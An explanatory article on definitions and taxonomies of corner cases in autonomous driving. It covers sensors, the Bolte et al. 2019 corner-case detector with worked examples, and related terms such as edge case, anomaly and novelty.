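# Corner cases in autonomous driving: definitions and taxonomies

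## How a self-driving car sees, predicts and learns

A corner case is, roughly, a situation that a self-driving system is not prepared for and that matters for safety. Examples can include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, low sun that blinds a camera, or a sofa lying on a motorway. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) proposed the first formal definition, under which a corner case occurs when the system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant place. Other researchers have since proposed competing definitions and sorted corner cases into levels and layers. Only some of them treat "edge case", "anomaly" and "novelty" as synonyms for "corner case".

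What a system is prepared for depends on its sensors, its software and the recordings from which it learned.

### What the sensors measure

Most self-driving cars carry cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels. LiDAR and radar do not register colour, so the car needs the camera to read a traffic light. But a single image does not measure distance directly, and darkness or glare degrades it.

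LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out its own laser beams and uses their reflections to build a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, put the range of its LiDAR at up to 300 metres in any light, enough to pick out a pedestrian on an unlit street a block away. LiDAR works less well in rain and fog, which scatter and weaken the beam, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026).

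Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog far better than light does, and it measures speed directly. A wave that bounces off an approaching object comes back at a higher frequency (the Doppler effect), and the size of the shift gives the object's radial velocity, its speed along the line to the sensor. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects by radar, points out that cameras and LiDAR have to infer motion from changes over time. However, a person crossing at right angles to the radar beam has almost no radial velocity, so the Doppler shift alone barely distinguishes them from a lamp post.

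Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the sensors like this:

| | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | High | None | None |
| Performance at night | Medium | High | High |
| Performance in rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Performance in fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Cost | Low | High | Medium |

In fog, radar is the only one of the three sensors that still works well, but its coarse resolution makes it the worst of them at identifying objects.

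Engineers combine the measurements from different sensors, a step they call sensor fusion. In an example from Waymo, a camera detects a stop sign that is only a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus, and the LiDAR data helps to identify the mistake. Waymo also fits its cars with microphones that can often locate a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026).

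Companies disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the hardware cost of a Waymo car at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that several types of sensor are "indispensable". Both companies have a financial interest in the answer. The disagreement matters for the study of corner cases because low sun, for example, may be a serious hazard to a car with one type of sensor but only a nuisance to a car with three.

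### One pedestrian, three stages

Classical driving software runs perception, prediction and planning in sequence, then a control stage turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) at night, and a woman is walking towards the road 40 metres ahead.

The car's perception system has to detect the pedestrian. One common method is semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns each pixel of the camera image a class such as road, car or person. LiDAR measures the distance. The output is a list entry describing a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, 2 metres from the edge of the car's lane and walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second.

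Prediction uses that entry to forecast where she will be over the next few seconds. She may stop at the kerb or keep walking. If she keeps walking, she will enter the lane after 1.4 seconds. The car needs 2.9 seconds to cover the 40 metres, and by then she will be 2 metres into the lane, directly in front of it.

Planning uses both forecasts to choose the car's path. With half a second of delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop, so detecting her at 40 metres leaves room to spare. If perception had detected her only at 20 metres, braking alone could not have stopped the car in time.

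Each stage can fail while the others work. Perception may miss a dark coat against a dark wall. Prediction may wrongly forecast that a correctly detected pedestrian will wait. Planning may receive a good forecast and still brake too late. A scene can also be dangerous when every visible object is harmless. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving-school example of a ball that rolls into the street. Perception can detect the ball correctly, but the danger is a child who may follow it and whom no sensor has detected yet.

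### End-to-end models

The chain loses information each time one module passes its output to the next. An entry that gives only the woman's position and speed omits that she is looking at her phone. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers often tune each module to a target only loosely related to good driving. For instance, a standard detection score may penalise missing a pedestrian behind a fence as heavily as missing one in the car's path.

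In the narrowest sense, an end-to-end model is a single network that takes in camera images and puts out steering commands. Guan and colleagues prefer a wider definition, in which a system is end-to-end if its developers train the whole mapping from sensor input to driving output for the final plan. Such a system may still contain recognisable stages. UniAD, an influential research model, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but all of them are trained to improve the planned path.

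Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems of this type. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that "pure end-to-end systems" do not meet the company's safety bar. The word "pure" matters because Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the cars in Waymo's commercial fleet also run a model trained end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), that model still produces an explicit list of objects, and a separate onboard program checks each path before the car follows it.

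The difference matters for classifying failures. An engineer can check an explicit object list to see whether the woman was on it, but may have only the wrong path to examine if the car uses a pure end-to-end network.

### Learning from recordings

All these networks learn from recorded data. In imitation learning, the most common starting point, cars record sensor data and what a human driver did. For each recorded moment, the model produces its own steering and acceleration, and a formula measures how much they differ from the driver's. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average difference over all recordings. The pattern of situations in those recordings is called the training distribution.

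Averages mostly reflect common cases. Suppose a fleet has stored just under a million clips of 10,000 kinds of situation. The most common kind has 100,000 clips, the next has half as many, the third has a third as many, and so on down to the rarest, which has 10.

| Kinds, ranked by frequency | Average clips per kind | Share of all clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 29,300 | 30% |
| 11 to 100 | 2,500 | 23% |
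| 101 to 1,000 | 255 | 23% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 26 | 24% |

A distribution of this shape has a long tail. Each kind in the bottom row is very rare, but together they make up almost a quarter of what the fleet encounters. If the model failed on all 26 clips of one such kind, its overall accuracy would drop by less than 0.003 percentage points, so training does little to correct the failure. Doubling the recordings would give only 52 clips of that kind.

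Real driving looks even more lopsided. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a dataset paper from Waymo, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for challenging rare events. Their automated search combined hand-written rules with a language model that can read images, and it returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total, which is about one mile in 3,000. Looser search rules would have produced a larger share.

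More data from ordinary driving does not fix this. Human drivers are also imperfect examples to imitate, since, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, they respond inconsistently to unusual events. If a model trained by imitation drifts slightly off the path a human would have taken, it reaches positions that the recordings seldom contain, and its errors can then compound until it leaves the route or hits something. Developers often add a second phase of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and earns rewards for safe behaviour. This lets them stage dangerous events as often as they like, provided that someone has thought of the event and the simulator reproduces it accurately.

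Whether something counts as rare depends on the dataset. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) counts terms across 14 merged driving datasets and finds police officers, ships and geese among the rarest. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), the paper behind the KITScenes LongTail dataset, starts from nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, and assigns everything outside the most frequent 80% to the long tail. Since 88% of the scenarios take place by day, all night driving falls into the tail. Night driving is common in everyday life, so something rare in a dataset is not necessarily rare or dangerous on the road.

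### Scene, situation and scenario

The literature on corner cases relies on the terms "scene", "situation" and "scenario", which people mix up in everyday speech. Most later authors in this field use the definitions from *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015).

A scene is "a snapshot of the environment". It includes the scenery (lanes, kerbs, buildings, weather and light), the dynamic elements (everything that moves or could move), the state and abilities of every actor and observer, and the relations among them. A scene can be complete and correct only in a simulator, since on a real road it is always some observer's incomplete view. For example, a perception system may be unable to distinguish a statue from a person standing still, and may classify the person as scenery.

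A situation consists of the parts of a scene that are relevant to choosing a behaviour at a particular moment, together with the goals and values that guide the choice. Ulbrich and colleagues give the example of a cyclist on a physically separate bike lane beside the road. If the car will go straight on at the next junction, the cyclist is part of the scene but not the situation, because the cyclist doesn't affect the decision. If the car will turn right across the bike lane, the cyclist is part of both.

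A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, linked by actions and events, that begins with an initial scene. For example, the car indicates, changes lane, then follows the new lane. Any initial scene can lead to many scenarios, and an actual drive follows one of them.

What counts as a corner case depends on whether it is defined as a scene, a scenario or a situation. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) shows three successive images of a junction where a turning car briefly hides a crossing pedestrian. The middle image, viewed as a single scene, looks harmless because the pedestrian is not visible. Only from the scenario, the sequence of images, can one tell that somebody is about to reappear. Bolte and colleagues write instead of unusual situations, a term that includes relevance to the driving task.

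### The operational design domain

No company offers a car that can drive itself everywhere. Developers design each system for a set of conditions, such as certain roads, weather and speeds, called its operational design domain. Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 within a fixed boundary and widened the area as its data confirmed that the cars could handle the conditions.

A domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did in November 2026, when California barred its cars from the state's freeways after they had entered construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in every market, saying it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations" (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

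Leaving the domain is different from meeting a corner case. A system built for dry roads leaves its domain when it snows, and it should notice this and stop safely. A sofa on a permitted road in permitted weather is a corner case inside the domain, even though nobody listed it. Bogdoll and colleagues make a related point about the tables of conditions and allowed values that usually define a domain. Such a table can generate odd combinations, but it leaves out anything its writers didn't think of and can't express a case that depends on the order of events.

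### Two uses for a detector

A corner-case detector is a program that scores how unusual and how critical the current input is. Bolte and colleagues distinguish two uses. Online, the detector runs in the moving car alongside the driving software and provides an extra warning. A warning could make the system rely more on radar when glare blinds the camera, or call in a remote human operator. Offline, the detector goes through recordings after the drive and picks out the few worth storing, labelling and using for training or tests. The search behind WOD-E2E was offline work of this kind. Waymo's "Critic" model also works offline and searches the fleet's logs for poor driving so that engineers can generate better alternatives for retraining.

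Errors matter less when the detector runs offline than when it runs in a moving car. Offline, it has more time and can use data recorded after the event, and a human can remove its mistakes. The reviewers of WOD-E2E discarded about 70% of what the automated search had found, which is acceptable when the result is a good dataset. In a moving car, the same proportion would mean that seven in every ten alarms were false, each possibly causing needless braking, and the detector would have to decide within a fraction of a second using only past images.

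Both uses require a definition of a corner case. Bolte and colleagues called detection "an ill-defined problem" because the field had no accepted definition. Without recordings labelled as corner cases, they could not calculate how often their detector missed one or raised a false alarm, so they showed examples from a demonstration video instead. People assembling a dataset also need a definition to decide which clips to keep, and safety testers need one to state what share of corner cases a car handles. Existing definitions differ on, for example, an empty road at night. It is in the tail under the KITScenes rule, but WOD-E2E has no category for darkness, and the 2019 definition excludes it because there is no object on the road to predict. A manufacturer that reported handling 99% of corner cases would therefore be making a different claim under each of the three.

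## The 2019 definition: an unpredictable relevant object in a relevant place

Bolte and colleagues, who worked at the Technical University of Braunschweig and at Volkswagen, wanted a definition that a program could apply to video from a single front camera. Their short version, which later authors usually quote, defines a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Their fuller version also specifies which system has to fail, defining a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location "that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict".

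The first author, Jan-Aike Bolte, has published as Jan-Aike Termöhlen since 2020. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the papers under both names as one person's work in its record *Jan-Aike Termöhlen*.

### The three conditions

Under the 2019 definition, an object must be unpredictable, belong to a relevant class, and be in a relevant place to count as a corner case.

Bolte and colleagues require unpredictability because they expect a driving system to deal with anything it can predict, however new or critical the situation is. They call a predictable situation a "don't care situation", but concede that other people might still count it as a corner case. A car that cuts in sharply would not be a corner case if the software had forecast the manoeuvre. This reasoning depends on a good forecast leading to a good reaction. But poor planning can make a car brake too late even when the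 forecast is correct, and the definition would exclude that failure.

The condition about class excludes objects that are unpredictable but don't matter to driving. An aircraft may enter the camera image unpredictably, but it is almost always irrelevant. Bolte and colleagues rate pedestrians, cyclists and "other moving objects on the ground" as highly relevant, but they give no general rule for deciding which other classes are relevant.

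Even a very unpredictable pedestrian is irrelevant if they are far enough from the car or from the path it will take. Relevance therefore depends on the car's plan, as it did for the cyclist on the separate bike lane.

### From video to a score

Bolte and colleagues turned the definition into a detector that gives every video frame a score from 0 to 1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel one of 19 classes. The classes come from Cityscapes, a collection of hand-labelled street images from 50 cities, described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016). Eight classes count as relevant: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

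Meanwhile, a second network receives the last few frames and generates the image that should come next. The detector subtracts the actual image from the predicted one. For a pixel i with predicted brightness x̂(i) and actual brightness x(i), the error is

e(i) = x̂(i) − x(i)

The detector then discards every error outside the eight relevant classes:

r(i) = e(i) if pixel i belongs to a relevant class, otherwise r(i) = 0

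Next comes location. Objects low in the image are usually close to the car, so each pixel gets a weight that depends on its row. If the image has H rows and h(i) is the pixel's row, counted from 0 at the bottom, the weight is

w(i) = 1 − h(i) / (H − 1)

The bottom row has a weight of 1 and the top row a weight of 0. Bolte and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity, and note that a real system would typically measure distance with LiDAR and estimate the time to collision. The raw score S of a frame is the sum over all pixels of the squared errors times their weights:

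S = Σ r(i)² · w(i)

Finally, the detector rescales S using the lowest and highest raw scores in a set of frames:

score = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

The set is the whole recording when detection runs offline, and can be all the frames so far or a separate validation set when it runs online. The user picks a threshold, and every frame that scores above it counts as a possible corner case. Computing the same sum over small patches, for example 32 by 32 pixels, shows where in the image the possible corner case is.

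Take an image of four rows and three columns. Suppose the prediction is exactly right for eight of the twelve pixels and wrong for the other four:

| Row | Weight | What is there | Label from the network | Error | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | 0 | Aircraft | Sky | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Distant pedestrian | Person | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 2/3 | Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | Person | 60 | 2,400 |
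| 0 (bottom) | 1 | Box lying in the lane | Road | 90 | 0 |

The raw score is 2,700. If the lowest raw score in the recording is 300 and the highest is 5,100, the frame scores (2,700 − 300) / (5,100 − 300) = 0.5.

The box adds nothing to the score because the network classified it as road. If the network had labelled it "car", it would have added 90² = 8,100, bringing the raw score to 10,800. The frame would then have had the highest score in the recording, 1.

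The rescaling compares frames only with each other, so the frame with the highest raw score in any recording gets a 1, even if the drive was uneventful. This works offline, when an engineer wants the hundred most unusual frames out of a million. But if a moving car compares each frame with the drive so far, every new maximum scores 1, and a new maximum is easy to reach early in the drive. Fixing the range on validation data avoids this, although a frame can then score above 1.

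The sum also favours large objects. For the same error per pixel, a car that covers ten times as many pixels as a child adds ten times as much. The row weight ignores horizontal position, so a pedestrian on the pavement counts as much as one in the self-driving car's lane at the same height in the image. The formulas also omit the self-driving car's future path, which is part of the definition.

The labels come from the current image, not the predicted one, so if a pedestrian disappears behind a building, the error falls on pixels labelled "building" and the detector discards it.

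### Three demonstration videos

Bolte and colleagues tested the idea on the three demonstration videos that come with Cityscapes. They trained their image predictors on two of the videos, tested them on the third, repeated this for each combination and averaged the results. They compared PredNet, an existing video-prediction network, with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an image from the compressed version, in this case the next frame.

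| | PredNet | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 319.19 | 209.78 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic version of the same error (higher is better) | 23.41 | 25.53 |
| Structural similarity, which compares visible structures (higher is better) | 0.795 | 0.721 |

The autoencoder's mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 14 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with about 18 for PredNet. PredNet did better on structural similarity. Bolte and colleagues chose the autoencoder because it was simpler to modify and because the corner-case score also uses squared errors. They did not compare either network with a simple baseline that repeats the previous frame.

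Raw errors were highest in finely textured parts of the image, where a small misplacement changes many pixels, so they blurred both the predicted and the actual image before subtracting. After blurring, the error stayed near zero for most ordinary driving and rose in a few clear peaks.

Three marked situations in one of the videos had medium to high scores. The highest came when a woman suddenly crossed the road on a bend. A nearby oncoming car also scored high. In the third, the car ahead was turning right while the driver of the recording car steered slightly left to overtake it.

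The situation that most people would pick got the highest score, which is encouraging. But this is one video, and without labelled corner cases the authors could only judge the score's peaks by eye. They planned to record staged corner cases with labels.

The overtaking example also points to a weakness in the design. The image predictor receives only past frames, not the driver's upcoming steering. When the car turns, the whole image shifts, so some of the prediction error comes from the car's own movement. A self-driving system could predict that movement from its planned path.

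### Cargo, a bear and a fallen tree

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopted the short wording of the definition and sorted corner cases into levels. Their examples include lost cargo on the street, a bear in the middle of a residential street, and a tree that a storm has blown onto the road. The 2019 detector could miss all three, for partly different reasons.

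Lost cargo isn't one of the benchmark's 19 classes. Cordts and colleagues label luggage, animals, chairs and movable rubbish bins "dynamic", and they leave that label out of the benchmark. The network still has to assign one of the 19 classes to every pixel, so it mislabels the cargo, and the score depends on which wrong class it chooses. Bolte and colleagues knew about this problem and wanted to add a separate detector for anomalies in single images.

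*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for detecting unexpected objects. It generates a new image from the labels a segmentation network assigns and compares it with the original. If the network labelled a box as road, the new image shows plain road where the box should be, and another network learns to recognise such differences. The method worked much better than those based on the segmentation network's uncertainty, but still raised false alarms.

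Better labels would not settle whether the box is unpredictable, because the definition does not specify what "predict" refers to. The motion of a box lying still is among the easiest on the road to forecast, but nobody could have forecast that the box would be there. Lost cargo is therefore a corner case only if "predict" refers to whether such an object would turn up at all, rather than how it will move. Breitenstein and colleagues' examples make sense only on that reading, while the video predictor mostly measures how predictable an object's motion is.

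The definition covers the bear more easily. The bear moves on the ground, so it fits Bolte and colleagues' description of relevant objects, and its next step is hard to forecast. The detector may miss it only because "animal" is not among its classes. Adding that class would solve the problem for bears but not for other unlisted objects. Breitenstein and colleagues recommend prediction error mainly for events that unfold over time. For unknown objects, they suggest other methods, such as measuring the segmentation network's uncertainty.

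The fallen tree shows a different problem with the class list. "Vegetation" is one of the 19 classes, so the network may label the tree correctly, and the detector then discards the error because trees don't normally move. A parked car doesn't move either, but it counts because cars can. Bolte and colleagues say they limited themselves to mobile objects within that paper, so the restriction is an implementation choice, not part of the definition. Adding vegetation to the list would not work, because every hedge beside the road would then count as relevant, and the row weight can't separate a hedge next to the lane from a tree lying across it.

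Later researchers dropped the list of mobile classes. In *CODA* (2022), a dataset of unusual road objects, an object matters if it blocks, or is about to block, a possible path of the car. A tree therefore counts if it lies across the lane but not if it is beside the road. The pipeline behind *nuReasoning* (2026) goes further and considers whether the object changes what the car does. A model that reads images and text rates driving clips from 1 to 10, and a clip gets only 3 or 4 if its unusual object doesn't affect the car's behaviour. This captures relevance well when the driver reacted properly. But if the driver overlooked a hazard and was lucky, the car's behaviour didn't change, and the clip could get a low rating even though engineers need such clips. Other researchers express relevance as a numerical weight on a model's errors.

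It is also unclear whether the definition covers a stationary obstacle that the car never detects. Suppose a truck has stopped across the lane and the car's software mistakes it for part of the background. The software then makes no forecast about the truck. Read strictly, the definition covers only wrong forecasts, and this is a failure of perception. A looser reading could include the truck, because a system can't predict an object it hasn't detected. Bolte and colleagues describe their detector as a criticality measure for the perception module, which favours the looser reading, but they don't say so in the definition.

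### An ordinary oncoming car

The oncoming car in the demonstration video is the opposite problem, because the detector gave a high score to something drivers meet all the time. Bolte and colleagues write that the car was "not predictable for our system", but their fuller wording is about what a modern autonomous driving system can't predict. Such a system should be able to forecast an oncoming car that stays in its lane, so by that wording the car was not a corner case unless it did something odd. The high score is a fault of the implementation, which uses a small network trained on two short videos as a stand-in for a modern driving system.

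The high score is unsurprising, because an oncoming car raises the score as it gets closer, even if its driver does nothing unusual. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, the dataset's video snippets contain 30 frames over 1.8 seconds, or one every 0.06 seconds. If both cars drive at 50 km/h, they get 1.7 metres closer between frames. At 60 metres, the oncoming car looks about 3% larger in each new frame. At 20 metres, it looks 9% larger, covers far more pixels and sits lower in the image, where the weights are higher.

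The detector also tests predictions only one frame, or 0.06 seconds, ahead, whereas planning needs forecasts several seconds ahead. A pedestrian walking steadily towards the kerb is easy to predict over 0.06 seconds but hard to predict over three seconds, because she may or may not stop. The detector may therefore give her a lower score than a car whose movement over the next few seconds is more predictable. To apply the definition, one would have to specify how far ahead the system must predict.

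### Who has to fail

Would a better predictor solve these problems? Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, tested a more recent version of the idea on 1,322 five-second clips of city driving. The network receives the positions, speeds and types of the road users instead of pixels, so texture and glare cannot affect it. From the first half of a clip, it predicts a compressed description of the second half, and the size of its error is the score. Jaiswal counted 577 of the clips (43.6%) as complex because their tags included, for example, turns across oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. The measure was average precision, which is high when the complex clips come near the top of the ranking:

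| Method for ranking the clips | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.512 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.489 |
| Assuming that everyone keeps their current speed and direction | 0.438 |
| Chance | 0.436 |

The trained network beat chance but only slightly outperformed the same network without training. Clips of stopping at a traffic light with no car in front had the highest average error, although this is an ordinary event. The constant-speed method did no better than chance. Jaiswal's explanation is that cars usually approach a difficult junction slowly and steadily, which makes them easy to forecast just before the difficult part. So two predictors can disagree widely about which clips are unpredictable.

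Large video models have a similar problem outside driving. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball that should stop when it falls onto a solid platform and keep falling when it drops over a gap. The model's prediction error was higher whenever the ball stopped, including on the platform, where stopping is normal. A threshold set on separate clips wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips as impossible. The error measured how hard a movement was for the model to predict, not whether something strange had happened.

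Models trained on real driving have a systematic gap in what they can predict. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines models that generate possible continuations of a driving scene, and traces their failures in dangerous situations to recordings that contain almost only encounters that ended safely. If nearly every pedestrian in the recordings stopped in time, a model may forecast that the next one will stop too. On the fuller wording, a pedestrian who doesn't stop would be a corner case for that model, as most people would expect. But a detector that uses the model's own error can't flag the case until the pedestrian has failed to stop.

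Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) quote the 2019 definition in *A-Eye* but let a person decide when the system has failed. Two people share control of a car in a simulator. One drives while seeing only the output of a segmentation network. The other sees the normal image and takes over if the first is about to do something dangerous. Each takeover marks a possible corner case. This method also catches the truck that the network doesn't recognise, because the driver can't see it on the screen and the other person has to take over.

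The measurement depends partly on the people in the experiment, who could label a takeover as an intervention out of boredom. Kowol and colleagues also stopped training the network early so that it would make more mistakes, and takeovers then came every 3.34 km on average. A better network would have produced fewer corner cases on the same roads. The recordings were still useful as training data. Adding them raised a fully trained network's score for outlining pedestrians in critical scenes from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Adding ordinary scenes with many pedestrians raised it to only 0.54.

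Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, call the 2019 definition "ambiguous" and instead define corner cases as inputs that the training data barely cover. Under their definition, whether something is a corner case depends on a particular dataset, whereas under the 2019 definition it depends on what counts as a modern driving system. As such systems improve, some corner cases stop being corner cases, so a label from 2019 may be wrong in 2026. Two companies can also label the same clip differently and both be right, because each is judging it by its own software. This is no problem for an engineer looking for one system's weaknesses, but a regulator comparing several systems would first have to choose a reference system and specify how many seconds ahead it must predict.

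## Corner case, edge case, anomaly and novelty

The term "corner case" already had a meaning in hardware and software testing when Bolte and colleagues defined it by what a driving system fails to predict. Suppose a chip must work at temperatures from −40 to 85 °C and at supply voltages from 3.0 to 3.6 volts. On a graph of temperature against voltage, the permitted conditions form a rectangle. A test at 85 °C and 3.3 volts lies on an edge of the rectangle because one value is at its limit, while a test at 85 °C and 3.0 volts lies in a corner because both are. Testers check the corners separately because heat and low voltage may each slow the circuit only a little but may together make it too slow to work.

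### One extreme value or several ordinary ones

In driving, the parameters include gradient, rain, light and traffic density. A street with a gradient of 30% on a dry, clear, quiet morning is an edge case in the testers' sense, because only the gradient is extreme. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives an example of a corner case that combines an iced-over road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Each condition is to be expected on its own, and only the combination is rare.

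This is looser than the chip example, since none of the four values has to be at its limit. Standards bodies have adopted the looser version. DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 vocabulary for testing automated vehicles, defines a corner case as a rare combination of values that challenges the system, although the system can cope with each value alone (quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases*, 2021). The British standards body BSI used almost the same wording in January 2020 but had removed the mention of the system's capabilities by June. The October version of BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires only a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) requires a single such value. The iced road is therefore a corner case for every car under BSI's definition, but only for cars that it challenges under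 the DIN SAE definition.

The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, give 20 single-limit tests but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. Thirty parameters give 60 single-limit tests and more than a billion corners, and testing values between the limits would add more cases. In a survey of people who test driving software, reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 58.9% of responses mentioned a lack of diversity in corner cases. One respondent said scenes like a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night were missing.

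### Why a handled edge case stops being one

Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" if the car is to deal with it safely. Once engineers have identified and handled it, it is no longer an edge case. The iced road is a corner case, but it is an edge case only if the combination affects the system in some new way that requires special design work. The term has little to do with limits, so a light haze that no human driver would remark on is an edge case if it makes perception fail.

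How rare an event is depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each of the four conditions in the iced-road example is present for 5% of driving time, independently of the others. All four then coincide for one driving hour in 160,000, which a private motorist would probably never experience. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would together encounter this combination for an average of 15 minutes a day. Real conditions are not independent, so such events come in clusters. Koopman, Kane and Black mention Halloween, when unusual-looking pedestrians appear everywhere on the same evening.

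Under this definition, a company can't support a safety claim by reporting what share of edge cases its cars handle, because a case stops being an edge case once they handle it. The company can only count the cases its cars have handled, and if a nearly endless number remain, handling even a large number may hardly improve safety.

Vater, Sonntag and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case and Corner Case*, tried to combine the two traditions. According to Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, they kept the requirement that a situation need design attention and added that it must be a boundary case of one parameter. They also added the word "novel" to include new things, such as e-scooters, that need not be rare. The two additions fit together poorly, since it is hard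 to say which parameter an e-scooter takes to its limit.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has since moved further from the testers' meaning. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) treats anything that training has not sufficiently covered as an edge case, and calls human opinions about what is rare or extreme irrelevant. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. His essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect as an edge case. That is hard to accept when a pedestrian might equally well wait or walk, because a car can guess wrong about her after any amount of training.

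### Triggering conditions

Safety engineers use the term "safety of the intended functionality", which does not depend on how rare a situation is. The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, and leaves hardware and software faults to another standard, ISO 26262. For example, ISO 21448 covers a working camera blinded by low sun, but not one with a broken circuit.

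A triggering condition is a condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction, which may lead to a hazardous event. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in an EU vocabulary, gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The sign may be ordinary, but the iced road is not a triggering condition for a car that drives on it safely.

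Rahmani and colleagues regard edge cases as examples of triggering conditions. This fits Koopman, Kane and Black's definition, in which an edge case exposes a defect, but not BSI's, since a rare value may not provoke a dangerous reaction. The standard also doesn't expect engineers to find every triggering condition. As ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains, a developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown, unsafe one.

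### Outlier, anomaly, out-of-distribution input and novelty

The remaining neighbours come from statistics and machine learning. Kowol and colleagues group anomalies, novelties and outliers together as things outside the normal operating parameters, by which they mean that the training data did not contain them. Narrower definitions keep the terms apart:

| Term | Definition | Example | Why the next term does not fit |
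|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | A data point far from the rest of a dataset | A speed of 120 km/h in recordings made almost entirely on city streets | The car was on a motorway, so its speed was not an anomaly |
| Anomaly | A departure from the expected pattern | A car driving the wrong way on a motorway | The training data includes wrong-way drivers, so the input is in distribution |
| Out-of-distribution input | An input unlike anything in the training distribution | Rain, for a model trained only in sunshine | Rain changes how the road looks but adds no new kind of object, so it is not a novelty |
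| Novelty | A kind of thing that the model has not met before | An e-scooter in the year e-scooters appeared | Its size and speed are close to a bicycle's, so it is not an outlier |

An out-of-distribution input does not have to be extreme. Koopman gives the example of a model trained on dry and wet roads and then used on a damp one. The damp road lies between two clusters of training data, and the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Testing only the limits of each parameter would miss this.

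Whether something is an anomaly depends on whose expectations are used to judge it. Schmidt and colleagues object to an earlier classification of traffic jams as anomalies because BMW and Daimler had automated driving systems that worked only in traffic jams, so a jam was the normal case for those cars.

### Any wrong behaviour

Researchers who test neural networks have also widened the term "corner case". *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses it both for rare inputs and for a model's incorrect behaviour. Its method starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter each network's output, then changes the image step by step so that one network's output moves away from the others' and inactive neurons become active. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so the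 method can find likely errors without anyone labelling the image.

DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging one per second on a laptop. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left for an image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it.

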